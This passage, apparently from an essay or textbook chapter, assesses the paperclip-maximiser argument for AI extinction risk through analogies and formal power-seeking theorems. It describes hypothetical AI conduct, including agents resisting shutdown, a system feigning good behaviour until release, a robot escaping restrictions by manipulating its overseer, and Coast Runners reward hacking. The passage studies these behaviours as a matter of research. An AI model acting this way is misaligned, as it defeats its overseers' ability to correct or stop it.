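According to the RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, extinction was not plausible in the three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". This conclusion applies only to those scenarios, so it does not answer the paperclip argument, in which killing people is not the machine's ultimate goal. A machine that covered the world's farmland with factories would kill people by a different route, although it would still have to overcome their resistance. The report also says that a capable adversary might combine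 several methods, which makes the danger harder to bound.

P5 also includes permanent disempowerment, which the study did not try to bound and which may require less than extinction. An AI that kept people alive and working for it would not need to manage without them, so Vermeer's fourth requirement, one of the strongest practical obstacles to extinction, would not apply.

### Declaring a capability out of reach

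Setting a limit too low is just as easy. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within weeks Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was right about the experiments he knew, which used more energy than they released. But he judged from the methods of his day, whereas the Los Alamos physicists compared energy losses and gains at every temperature.

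People make Rutherford's mistake about AI when they assume that no system will ever do something because current systems can't. The research organisation METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A correction in March had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with this increase.

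METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. That ceiling comes from the test, so we could not infer that AI had stopped improving if later results stayed near 16 hours. The tasks are also mostly in software, where a model can often check its own work, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do any job that takes a person two days.

Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it could no longer measure improvement. Epoch had by then corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to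 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But even if half the original problems had been unanswerable, a model that could solve the rest would have scored 50%, far above 5%. Anyone who wrote "cannot do research-level mathematics" into P4 in July 2025 would have had to remove it 14 months later. Many forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Results on a computer may not carry over to physical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

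The trial is good evidence that a model can do well on written tests without helping a beginner much in the laboratory. But it used models from mid-2025, when the best score on Tier 4 was about 5%. Until somebody repeats it with models from 2026, it is weak evidence about what current systems can do, and even weaker evidence about the much more capable machine in P4.

Each limit in P4 should therefore come with the reason for it and, where it depends on current technology, a date. "Cannot keep a chip factory running without people" is true in October 2026 but will need checking again as robots improve, whereas "cannot send signals faster than light" should still be true in 2100.

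## Testing an analogy before relying on it

When people can't calculate what a superintelligent machine would do, they often compare it with something familiar, such as a company, a pet or an atomic bomb. An argument from analogy starts with similarities between the familiar case (the source) and the unfamiliar one (the target), and concludes that something else true of the source is also true of the target. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the Sun and rotate as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that those planets have living things too.

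### The connection behind the similarities

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps something similar could live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But the earlier Mars is the more promising place for life, because cold makes life harder.

Bartha argues in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) that a good argument from analogy states a clear relationship in the source and gives reason to think that it could extend to the target. He calls these requirements prior association and potential for generalisation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). An argument fails the second requirement if we know of a critical difference, meaning that the target lacks something the relationship depends on.

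One of his examples is whether the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, just as the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. In a rectangle with sides a and b, fixing the perimeter fixes a + b. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the area ab is largest when a = b. In a box with edges a, b and c, fixing the surface area fixes ab + bc + ca. The product of those three terms is (abc)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the volume is largest when ab = bc = ca, which makes the box a cube. The argument works because the fact about sums and products extends from two numbers to three, and it doesn't matter how much a rectangle looks like a box.

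An analogy passes Bartha's test if the target shares at least one critical feature with the source and isn't known to lack any, according to *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's review of Bartha's book of the same title. Passing makes the conclusion plausible, which here means only that it deserves investigation. Easwaran worried that the test was too weak until he read Bartha's comparison with buying a used car. If a buyer is still considering one car, she should also keep considering a second that shares some features she cares about and has no known differences that matter to her, even if she knows less about it.

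Almost any analogy with superintelligence will pass a check for known critical differences, because we know too little about superintelligence to have found many. A reader therefore needs to keep track of the possible differences nobody has checked, as well as the known ones.

Nor can anyone reduce the test to a formula. John Norton argues that facts about the particular case support each analogy, and Bartha (2020) agrees with him that there is no universal formal scheme. But Bartha's account does suggest a procedure:

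1. State the conclusion about AI, and say whether it is a possibility claim, a tendency claim or a forecast.
2. Explain what produced the result in the source.
3. Pick out the features that this explanation needs, and ignore other resemblances.
4. List the known differences, and check whether any of them removes a needed feature. Keep a separate list of features that nobody has checked.
5. Name a rival analogy that a well-informed opponent would choose, and test it in the same way.

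The last two steps are there because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who favour an analogy emphasise the similarities and its critics emphasise the differences. An analogy that looked convincing on its own can also fail when compared with a clearly better one.

### Evolution and unintended goals

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few of us try to have as many descendants as possible. We want food, sex, friendship and status, and many of us use contraception. By analogy, developers might train an AI to do one thing and end up with a system that pursues a different goal. This bears on P2, because an unintended goal could easily leave out human survival.

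People draw two conclusions from the analogy. The weaker one is that selecting for a result need not produce something that wants that result. The stronger one is that AI training tends to produce unintended goals.

In the usual explanation of the human case, selection favoured genes that built brains with simple drives, such as a liking for sweet food, because those drives led to more surviving children in the conditions of the time. Each brain then learned from its own experience, guided by these drives. When conditions changed, people kept the drives, but following them no longer led as reliably to more children.

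Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training lacks the features this explanation needs. His main differences are these:

| Feature | Human evolution | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What selection or training changes | Genes, which set up a brain that still has to learn | The network that does the learning |
| Control over what the learner picks up | None during a person's lifetime | Developers can monitor and correct the model as it learns |
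| What happens in new conditions | New brains grow up and learn in those conditions | A model that has already been through training meets new inputs |

Someone who grew up with contraception and fast food did all her learning in the modern world. She is not a Stone Age hunter who has moved to a modern city, so comparing her with one doesn't show how a single trained system behaves when its circumstances change.

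Pope concludes that developers could repeat evolution's failure only by doing something very strange. They would have to create a learner inside their training process, with a target that didn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process around it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps. Its cars would explode, but other carmakers would learn nothing from that. He would stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI development, even as an illustration.

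Defenders of the analogy can reply that they need only the weaker conclusion that selecting for an outward result doesn't settle what the selected creature or machine wants. Human beings are one example of this, since many different inner workings can produce the same result.

This reply works against the claim that every process of selection produces something that wants what the process selected for, because one counterexample refutes that claim, whatever its mechanism. If the claim is only about gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a network's connections, the reply fails because evolution is not gradient descent and so can't be a counterexample. The weaker conclusion is therefore sound, but it supports only a claim about what is possible. The stronger conclusion needs evidence that training shares evolution's weakness, and the differences Pope points out are good reasons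 to doubt that the human case provides it.

One of those differences may have shrunk since 2023, because models now often reason at length before they answer. A commenter on Pope's post suggests that very long reasoning on hard problems comes close to meeting Pope's conditions. Another commenter replies that developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. They add that the model begins this stage with some representation of human values. Their first point holds only while the reasoning remains readable, and they expect developers to move away from readable reasoning.

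People who use the analogy to support P2 rarely mention that it counts against P1. Selection for a single quantity produced creatures with many desires, who mostly don't maximise anything. If AI training worked the same way, we should expect systems with a mixture of aims, quite unlike a paperclip maximiser.

The obvious alternative to the evolution analogy is how a person learns within one lifetime. Pope considers this more informative than evolution, though he calls that a very low bar. The brain's reward system corresponds to the training process, and the person's values are the result. The resemblance is closer because experience adjusts the brain directly, as training adjusts a network. But the results vary, so parents who praise a child for sharing may raise a generous adult or one who shares only when somebody is watching. Like evolution, this comparison allows for unintended goals,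 but it gives less reason to expect them every time.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Some writers infer from this comparison that a modest lead in intelligence can bring overwhelming power, which would support P4.

Brain size can't be the whole explanation, because an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though most of them are in a part of the brain that mainly coordinates movement. Pope's explanation is culture. He supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Nearly everything most animals learn is lost when they die. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture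 could advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

According to this explanation, progress accelerated suddenly because an enormous amount of learning had been going to waste. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI, since developers already put most of their computing power into a few large training runs. He accepts that AI could still advance very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. Those possibilities deserve attention, but the evidence for them has to come from AI itself, not from a comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

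Under P4, the system also succeeds against opposition. Chimpanzees didn't build the first humans, couldn't test them or switch them off, and never knew that they had a rival. People may be able to build an AI, test it, switch it off and recognise it as a rival, at least early on. This difference makes the comparison weak support for P4, but the comparison does show that a physically weaker species can come to control a stronger one.

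### Pets, wild and tame

Ajeya Cotra has compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but as an adult it could tear off somebody's face, however well its owners treat it. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever instead.

The difference between these animals is mostly breeding. Owners of a baby chimpanzee can influence only its upbringing, whereas people have selected dogs for thousands of years for their ability to live with us. From 1959, Soviet researchers bred from the tamest foxes in each generation, and within a few decades they had foxes that sought out human company. Dogs and foxes show that people can sometimes get the friendliness they select for. AI developers also keep the versions whose behaviour they like, so these examples are a reason to doubt P2.

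Breeding worked because the breeders could see how the animals behaved, and because the animals didn't know what the breeders were looking for. A fox can't pretend to be tame for years so that it will be chosen for breeding, but a machine capable enough for P4 might work out what its developers wanted and behave well until they released it. The comparison with dogs is therefore less reassuring about powerful systems, such as the one in the paperclip argument, than about weak ones.

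### Companies that press against the rules

Companies are powerful, and many pursue a fairly simple target, so they are natural sources for P1 and P3. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) compares companies with machine-learning systems. Both pursue some reward within constraints, and for both it is hard to specify everything that matters. An employer can't write a contract that covers every situation an employee will meet, and a developer has the same difficulty writing a reward for an AI.

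The part of their comparison most relevant to P3 is that an optimiser often goes to the limit of what a rule allows, where a small mistake in the rule can do a lot of harm. Suppose a factory earns more for every extra tonne of waste it discharges, and the law allows ten tonnes a year. If it maximises profit within the law, it will discharge exactly ten. In problems where the reward and the constraints are all linear, some best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that this isn't true of every problem, but they suggest a simple check for companies. If removing a law would increase a company's profits, the law was holding it back, and they take corporate lobbying as strong evidence that this is common.

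LaCroix and Bengio argue mainly in the other direction, from machines to companies. Deep learning succeeded at many tasks where programmers had failed to write adequate rules, so they suggest that regulators might do better with broad principles than with detailed rules. They call their analogy strong by guidelines that Bartha collected, such as "the more similarities, the stronger the analogy", but Bartha says these guidelines are often too vague to provide much insight. LaCroix and Bengio admit that they haven't listed any differences between machines and companies.

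Some of the missing differences are critical to the paperclip argument. A company acts through people, who can refuse instructions, resign or talk to a journalist. It needs living customers and workers, and a court can dissolve it. Few companies pursue profit whatever the consequences, so they are doubtful examples even for P1. They support part of P3, because they show that an organisation with a target will often push against limits when doing so helps it meet the target. But they are poor evidence that it would win against determined opposition (P4) or that humanity would die as a result (P5).

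### The charge of selective choice

Barnett's 2024 remark about golden retrievers was part of a wider complaint that people who worry about AI choose frightening comparisons without showing that they are better than reassuring ones. He said these people prefer chimpanzees to dogs, and human evolution to learning within a lifetime, and criticise comparisons with toasters or Google Maps much more strictly than their own. He accepts that analogies can explain an idea or convey a picture, but thinks people mistake these uses for arguments. Anyone using past cases to estimate how often something happens should look for all the relevant cases, including the ones that don't fit.

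Several readers replied that nobody can do without analogies here, because no one has a working theory of future AI systems, and extending current trends also involves choosing which past cases to learn from. One critic pointed out that Barnett's own picture, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", makes readers think of children. Barnett answered that he had labelled that passage a picture, not an argument.

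Another critic defended the comparison with aliens because it reflects how little we know, whereas comparing future systems with today's language models could make us overconfident. Barnett replied that "alien" also brings to mind a specific creature from films, one with no shared history with us and a fixed plan to exterminate us. Others said that we should judge an analogy by the point it is used to make, not by its source. Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day, for example, works even though the two differ in most ways.

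Whether it matters that a speaker chose examples selectively depends on the kind of claim. One chimpanzee attack is enough to refute the claim that animals raised with affection never attack the people who raised them, and the speaker may pick the clearest case. To estimate how often such animals attack, the speaker must also count animals like golden retrievers. Barnett's complaint is therefore strongest against people who use a few alarming cases to support a forecast or a claim about a tendency, and it has little force against someone who cites a single case to show that something is possible.

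### Nuclear weapons and the government of AI

The nuclear analogy is mostly about what governments should do, so it has little bearing on P1, P2 or P3. It matters more for P4, because effective institutions would be part of the opposition a dangerous system had to overcome.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics often reject the comparison because AI is software with countless uses, and private companies develop most of it. Hatz answers that some uses of the nuclear case don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

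An analogy can supply concepts. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. In their version, a country holds back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its AI systems. The nuclear case also provides warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead would fail too. Finally, governments once seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international body, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI seem less absurd.

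Close similarity matters again when someone uses an analogy to recommend a policy. We can use the idea of deterrence to ask whether rival countries could sabotage each other's AI systems, but deterrence will work only if they could. Bartha's procedure can also test the analogy with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can do their job because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is physical, scarce and radioactive. AI software has none of these properties, and once someone has released a trained model, other people can copy it without repeating the training. Advanced chips are physical and come from only a few suppliers, but they are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. It is more useful to judge the analogy separately for software and chips than as a whole, because it fails for software and partly holds for chips.

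Hatz excluded works on the analogy that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample probably contains fewer outright sceptics. It is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of how good the analogy is. There is also only one history of nuclear weapons, and nobody can rerun the Cold War to find out whether the world avoided nuclear war through good policy or luck.

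### When several analogies add up

One guideline Bartha collected is that several analogies for the same conclusion strengthen it. As with models that agree, this is reasonable only if the analogies could fail independently.

People compare AI to aliens, a summoned demon, and a baby chimpanzee. In each comparison, people bring in a mind they didn't shape. If training gives AI systems largely human concepts and habits, all three fail for the same reason, so using all of them is hardly better than using one.

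The analogies to evolution and the employment contract are less alike. Both suggest that a system can serve a measure without serving the purpose behind it, but for different reasons. Genes set up brains that then learn for themselves, whereas nobody writing a contract can foresee every situation. Even if Pope is entirely right about evolution, the problem with contracts remains. Together the two analogies therefore give more support than either alone, though only to the claim that such failures are possible and worth looking for. We can test whether two analogies are independent by asking what discovery would defeat one and checking whether it would also defeat the other.

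### From an analogy to a test

An analogy can refute a claim that something is impossible, provided the source of the analogy is an actual example of that thing. For instance, the existence of human beings refutes the claim that no physical process can produce general intelligence. But it doesn't show how likely a particular company is to build a machine with general intelligence, or what that machine would want.

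An analogy can also suggest a mechanism to look for. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new drug made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which people had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the drug, now known as Demerol, might relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people showed that he was right. Nineteenth-century physicists were wrong to suppose that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They searched for musical patterns in the light for years, until quantum theory provided an entirely different explanation.

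Before the tests, nobody could have told from the comparisons alone which would succeed. Benjamin Franklin seems to have understood this in 1749, when he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal rods attracted electricity, so he thought they would probably attract lightning too. He ended the argument with "Let the experiment be made." Researchers can now test the claim that training produces unintended goals by experimenting on trained models.

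## Using formal models and knowing what they prove

Nobody should build a machine able to overpower humanity just to find out whether it would, so some researchers have turned to mathematics. Most of their work concerns P3, the premise that gaining resources and resisting interruption help a system achieve its goal more than they hinder it.

A theorem has two advantages over an informal argument: its assumptions are stated exactly, and anyone who accepts them must accept the conclusion. But a proof can't show that the assumptions are true of the world. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, assumes a flat surface. On the Earth's curved surface, a triangle can run from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator, and back to the Pole. It has three right angles, and each side is about 10,000 kilometres long. Applying the theorem would give about 14,000 kilometres for one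 of those sides, even though the proof contains no mistake.

### Four outcomes and an off switch

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorems about P3. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always takes the actions that earn the most reward. They ask what such an agent will tend to do when we don't know how much reward each state gives.

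In a small example, people are about to switch an agent off. If it lets them, the result is outcome A. If it stays on, it can choose among outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each outcome an independent random value from the same distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the best choice in 75% of cases. The agent doesn't need to fear death or love power to stay on, because staying on is usually the only way to get the outcome it wants most.

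Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If the four values are uniform between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5. Staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three draws. The full definition is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

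A reward function is a rule that assigns each state a reward. The theorems show that, for most reward functions, one state has at least as much power as another if it offers a copy of all the other's options, and perhaps more. They also show that agents concerned with their long-run average reward tend not to settle permanently in any one state. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. For example, if the maze and ghosts in the video game Pac-Man stay the same, staying alive is still best under most scoring rules.

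Having more options isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is the best one for only a third of goals. Similarly, suppose trains to three towns leave from a central station, and trains to two of those towns also leave from a nearer one. The central station offers more options, but if a traveller is equally likely to want any of the three towns, the nearer station is better two times in three.

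### What "most" means

Suppose the developers make the agent more willing to be switched off by adding 0.5 to the value of A. If the values were uniform between 0 and 1 before this change, staying on is now best in only about 27% of cases. If they add c instead of 0.5, where c is between 0 and 1, the proportion is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

If resisting the switch costs the agent 0.5, staying on is also best in about 27% of cases, because subtracting 0.5 from B, C and D has the same effect as adding 0.5 to A. The original case included no such cost, although P3 is about costs as well as gains.

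Developers can't solve the problem just by making the bonus large. A bonus of 0.9 brings the figure down to about 1.4%, but the agent would then nearly always switch itself off when it could, so nobody would buy it.

The bonus is consistent with the theorems under Turner and colleagues' definition of "most". They take one assignment of values to outcomes, rearrange the values in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each choice. In the small case, the bonus can go to A, B, C or D. Staying on is best in 27% of cases if the bonus goes to A, and in 91% if it goes to B, C or D. So three of the four arrangements favour staying on, as the theorem requires.

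The count gives all four arrangements equal weight, but developers who want a working off switch will try to put the bonus on A. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that they may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

How reasonable equal weights are depends on how much control developers have over an AI's goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. It compares AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need fuel. If developers had no influence, equal weights would be a fair first guess. But goals that are hard to predict need not be evenly spread, just as a beginner's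 dart is much more likely to land near the board than behind the thrower, even though nobody can predict exactly where.

We hardly need the theorems to judge the paperclip maximiser itself, because P1 and P2 already describe its goal and we can ask directly whether it would make more paperclips by staying on. The theorems matter when someone extends P3 to systems whose goals nobody knows.

Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that real tasks usually hide some information from the agent and that trained systems rarely act optimally. You could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win, because you don't know which ticket it is. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they don't yet understand when power-seeking would disempower others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*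 (2022), extends the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible. It also suggests that optimal agents would tend to seek nearly all available resources and so come into conflict with people, but Turner calls this speculation.

### From keeping options open to taking over

The paperclip argument depends on that speculation. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that people often treat as one. "Goal Realization" is the claim that some things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people want to rule the world, and although money would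 help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

He argues that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make a system that was already trying to take over hard to stop, but it doesn't explain why the system would try. Power in Turner's sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

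Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on representing shutdown as a single state. He imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. In the small case, replacing A with six such states would give nine outcomes, and the agent would prefer B, C or D in only a third of cases. With enough dream states, the same theorem implies that most agents tend to go to Dreamland and stay there.

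The defender then has two unattractive replies. If agents really would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly, we can predict little about its behaviour from the number of states, and the original counting argument is no longer convincing.

A defender can answer that B, C and D differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas one sheep-counting state is much like another. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to care about, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

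In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later version of his argument, Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If it values being switched off most, it will let people switch it off, however many rearrangements would have made it resist. Those rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them instead. His earlier paper makes a similar point about someone who can help, insult, mug or murder an old lady. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour harming her, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

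He also complains that the models make agents clever enough to overcome humanity but too simple to represent any reason not to. He cites a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence that real systems need not be like this. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it still refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what a much more capable system would do when acting on its own.

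Thorstad accepts the proofs and isn't surprised that agents would seek power in Turner's sense. He also accepts that some faulty goals may arise in training and escape detection. He denies that the leading arguments establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but he doesn't claim to have shown it is false. He criticises two models in detail and expects many of his criticisms to apply to other models built in the same way.

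### Random desires and small biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He accepts the defenders' claim, which Thorstad disputes, that if nobody designs her desires carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks which choices such desires would favour.

Gallow makes the random draw precise with three conditions. We expect every possible world to satisfy Sia equally well. We think each world is as likely to exceed that expectation by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And learning how much she values one world gives us no information about how much she values another.

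Under these conditions, he proves that for any two acts in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. If she has to choose between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, and no later choices follow, she is equally likely to do either. With three or more acts, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, provided the random values follow the same bell curve. Suppose two acts each have a guaranteed outcome and a third leads to either of two other outcomes with equal probability. Sia will choose each guaranteed act about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30% of the time.

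This bias is small, and it doesn't clearly favour the behaviour Bostrom predicted. If Sia improves her own mind, she may leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose. Surviving may also leave more to chance if her presence is disruptive.

Gallow finds that the agent is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The second bias explains the 75% in the small case. If the agent stayed on but received B, C or D at random, staying on would be best only half the time. The extra 25 percentage points come from being able to choose, so an agent with random desires has no general reason to value survival that brings no choices.

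Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the downsides are small means assuming something about its desires. For example, a machine that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculations to destroy humanity.

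Gallow concedes that instrumental convergence contains some truth, which may give us reasons to worry. He denies that Sia would be biased towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such. He also denies that the biases he did find make catastrophe the default outcome, and thinks they support that conclusion weakly at best.

One objection to his argument is that real goals assign similar values to similar worlds. A paperclip maximiser values a world with a million paperclips almost exactly as much as one with a million and one, but under Gallow's third condition the two values are unrelated. Another objection is that over a long series of decisions, an agent with almost any random goal would do better by gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied online that he was not at all confident about what randomly chosen desires would favour in that case. As Bales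 and colleagues point out, he also assumes random desires, so his negative results may be no better a guide to real systems than the positive ones.

### Later work on convergence

Researchers have replaced some of the idealisations in the original theorems. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to agents that don't choose optimally. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published a version for trained agents. They assume that a trained agent has some goal consistent with its training, and reason about all the goals that fit. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews this work, observes that this replaces the assumption of optimality with another idealisation. The new assumption is an improvement if trained systems have stable goals, but someone has to show that they do.

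In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines instrumental convergence in three ways, from weak to strong, and thinks there is something importantly right about the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he also proves that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options. One plan might bring an agent more money and another more allies, with neither giving it more power overall. Knowing that the agent seeks power then doesn't help us predict which plan it will choose.

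Tarsney argues that such predictions should be more useful when an agent has an opportunity to gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would be well placed to achieve almost any goal. P3 is therefore easier to defend for the machine in P4, which could defeat human opposition, than for a weaker one. But it is then circular to use P3 as evidence that a system would become that powerful.

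Other philosophers have questioned how far particular goals converge. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, one of the tendencies that Gallow accepts, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AI systems may want some power, but doubt that they would want it strongly enough to destroy humanity. They compare AI systems with countries, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because countries also care a little about people elsewhere. This is a good reason not to infer extinction from power-seeking alone, but it doesn't help with a paperclip maximiser, which under P2 gives no value to people.

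### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model must contain to be informative about extinction. They begin with Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that almost any goal we could specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. The name comes from an economists' rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The hypothesis covers only unlimited optimisation, so it doesn't predict how much optimisation would be dangerous or whether anyone will achieve it.

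They explain their method with a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss, because it is pointing directly at the Moon, which will move before the rocket arrives. A model can test Bob's argument without being accurate enough to predict the flight, but it must include the direction of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and allow Alice and Bob to work out how long the rocket takes. A diagram with a stationary Moon can't test the argument. A diagram with a moving Moon may not be enough either if it leaves out the Moon's diameter, because Alice and Bob can't then tell whether the rocket will hit the edge.

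The same method needs an argument for extinction to work on. Kovarik and colleagues use this one, without endorsing it:

- **A1.** Our attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
- **A2.** Without further constraints, a badly specified goal gives the agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or dismantle it for resources.
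- **A3.** Disruption carried to the extreme would make humanity extinct, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People may also resist, which gives the agent a reason to remove them first.
- **A4.** Restrictions will fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent, because the world offers many ways round them.

A robot with orders to stay inside a chalk circle illustrates A4. It could persuade someone outside to follow its instructions, build a second robot from its own parts, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something its makers never foresaw, such as manipulating its overseer into withdrawing the order.

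Each step of the argument sets a condition on the model. For A1, concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic parts of the model, as they would be if the agent had two buttons marked "help" and "harm". For A2, the agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything. For A3, some outcomes must represent human extinction. For A4, the model must include at least one feature that could give the agent a way round restrictions: other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly, the ability to make copies, restrictions that exist inside the world, where the agent could tamper with them, or possibilities unknown to the designer.

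Two further conditions apply to any subject. The designers must have built or chosen the model mainly because they thought it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous proof, excellent experts must also be able to find strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal. A model that fails only the second condition could still be useful for experiments.

### Three models against the conditions

The small case with outcomes A to D is one candidate. Another is the Bit Universe, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. It contains several regions, each with the same number of bits. A bit is 1 if it is unspent, 0 if it is spent, and X if it is disordered. The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximise the weighted total of 1s. People live in one of the regions.

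The third candidate is Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. Developers rewarded an AI system for scoring points, hoping it would learn to win races. Bales and colleagues describe how it instead steered in circles to keep collecting points.

| Condition | Outcomes A to D | Bit Universe | Coast Runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers aimed for a reasonably accurate model of the danger. | No, it illustrates a theorem. | Partly, as a toy model of resource use | No, it is entertainment. |
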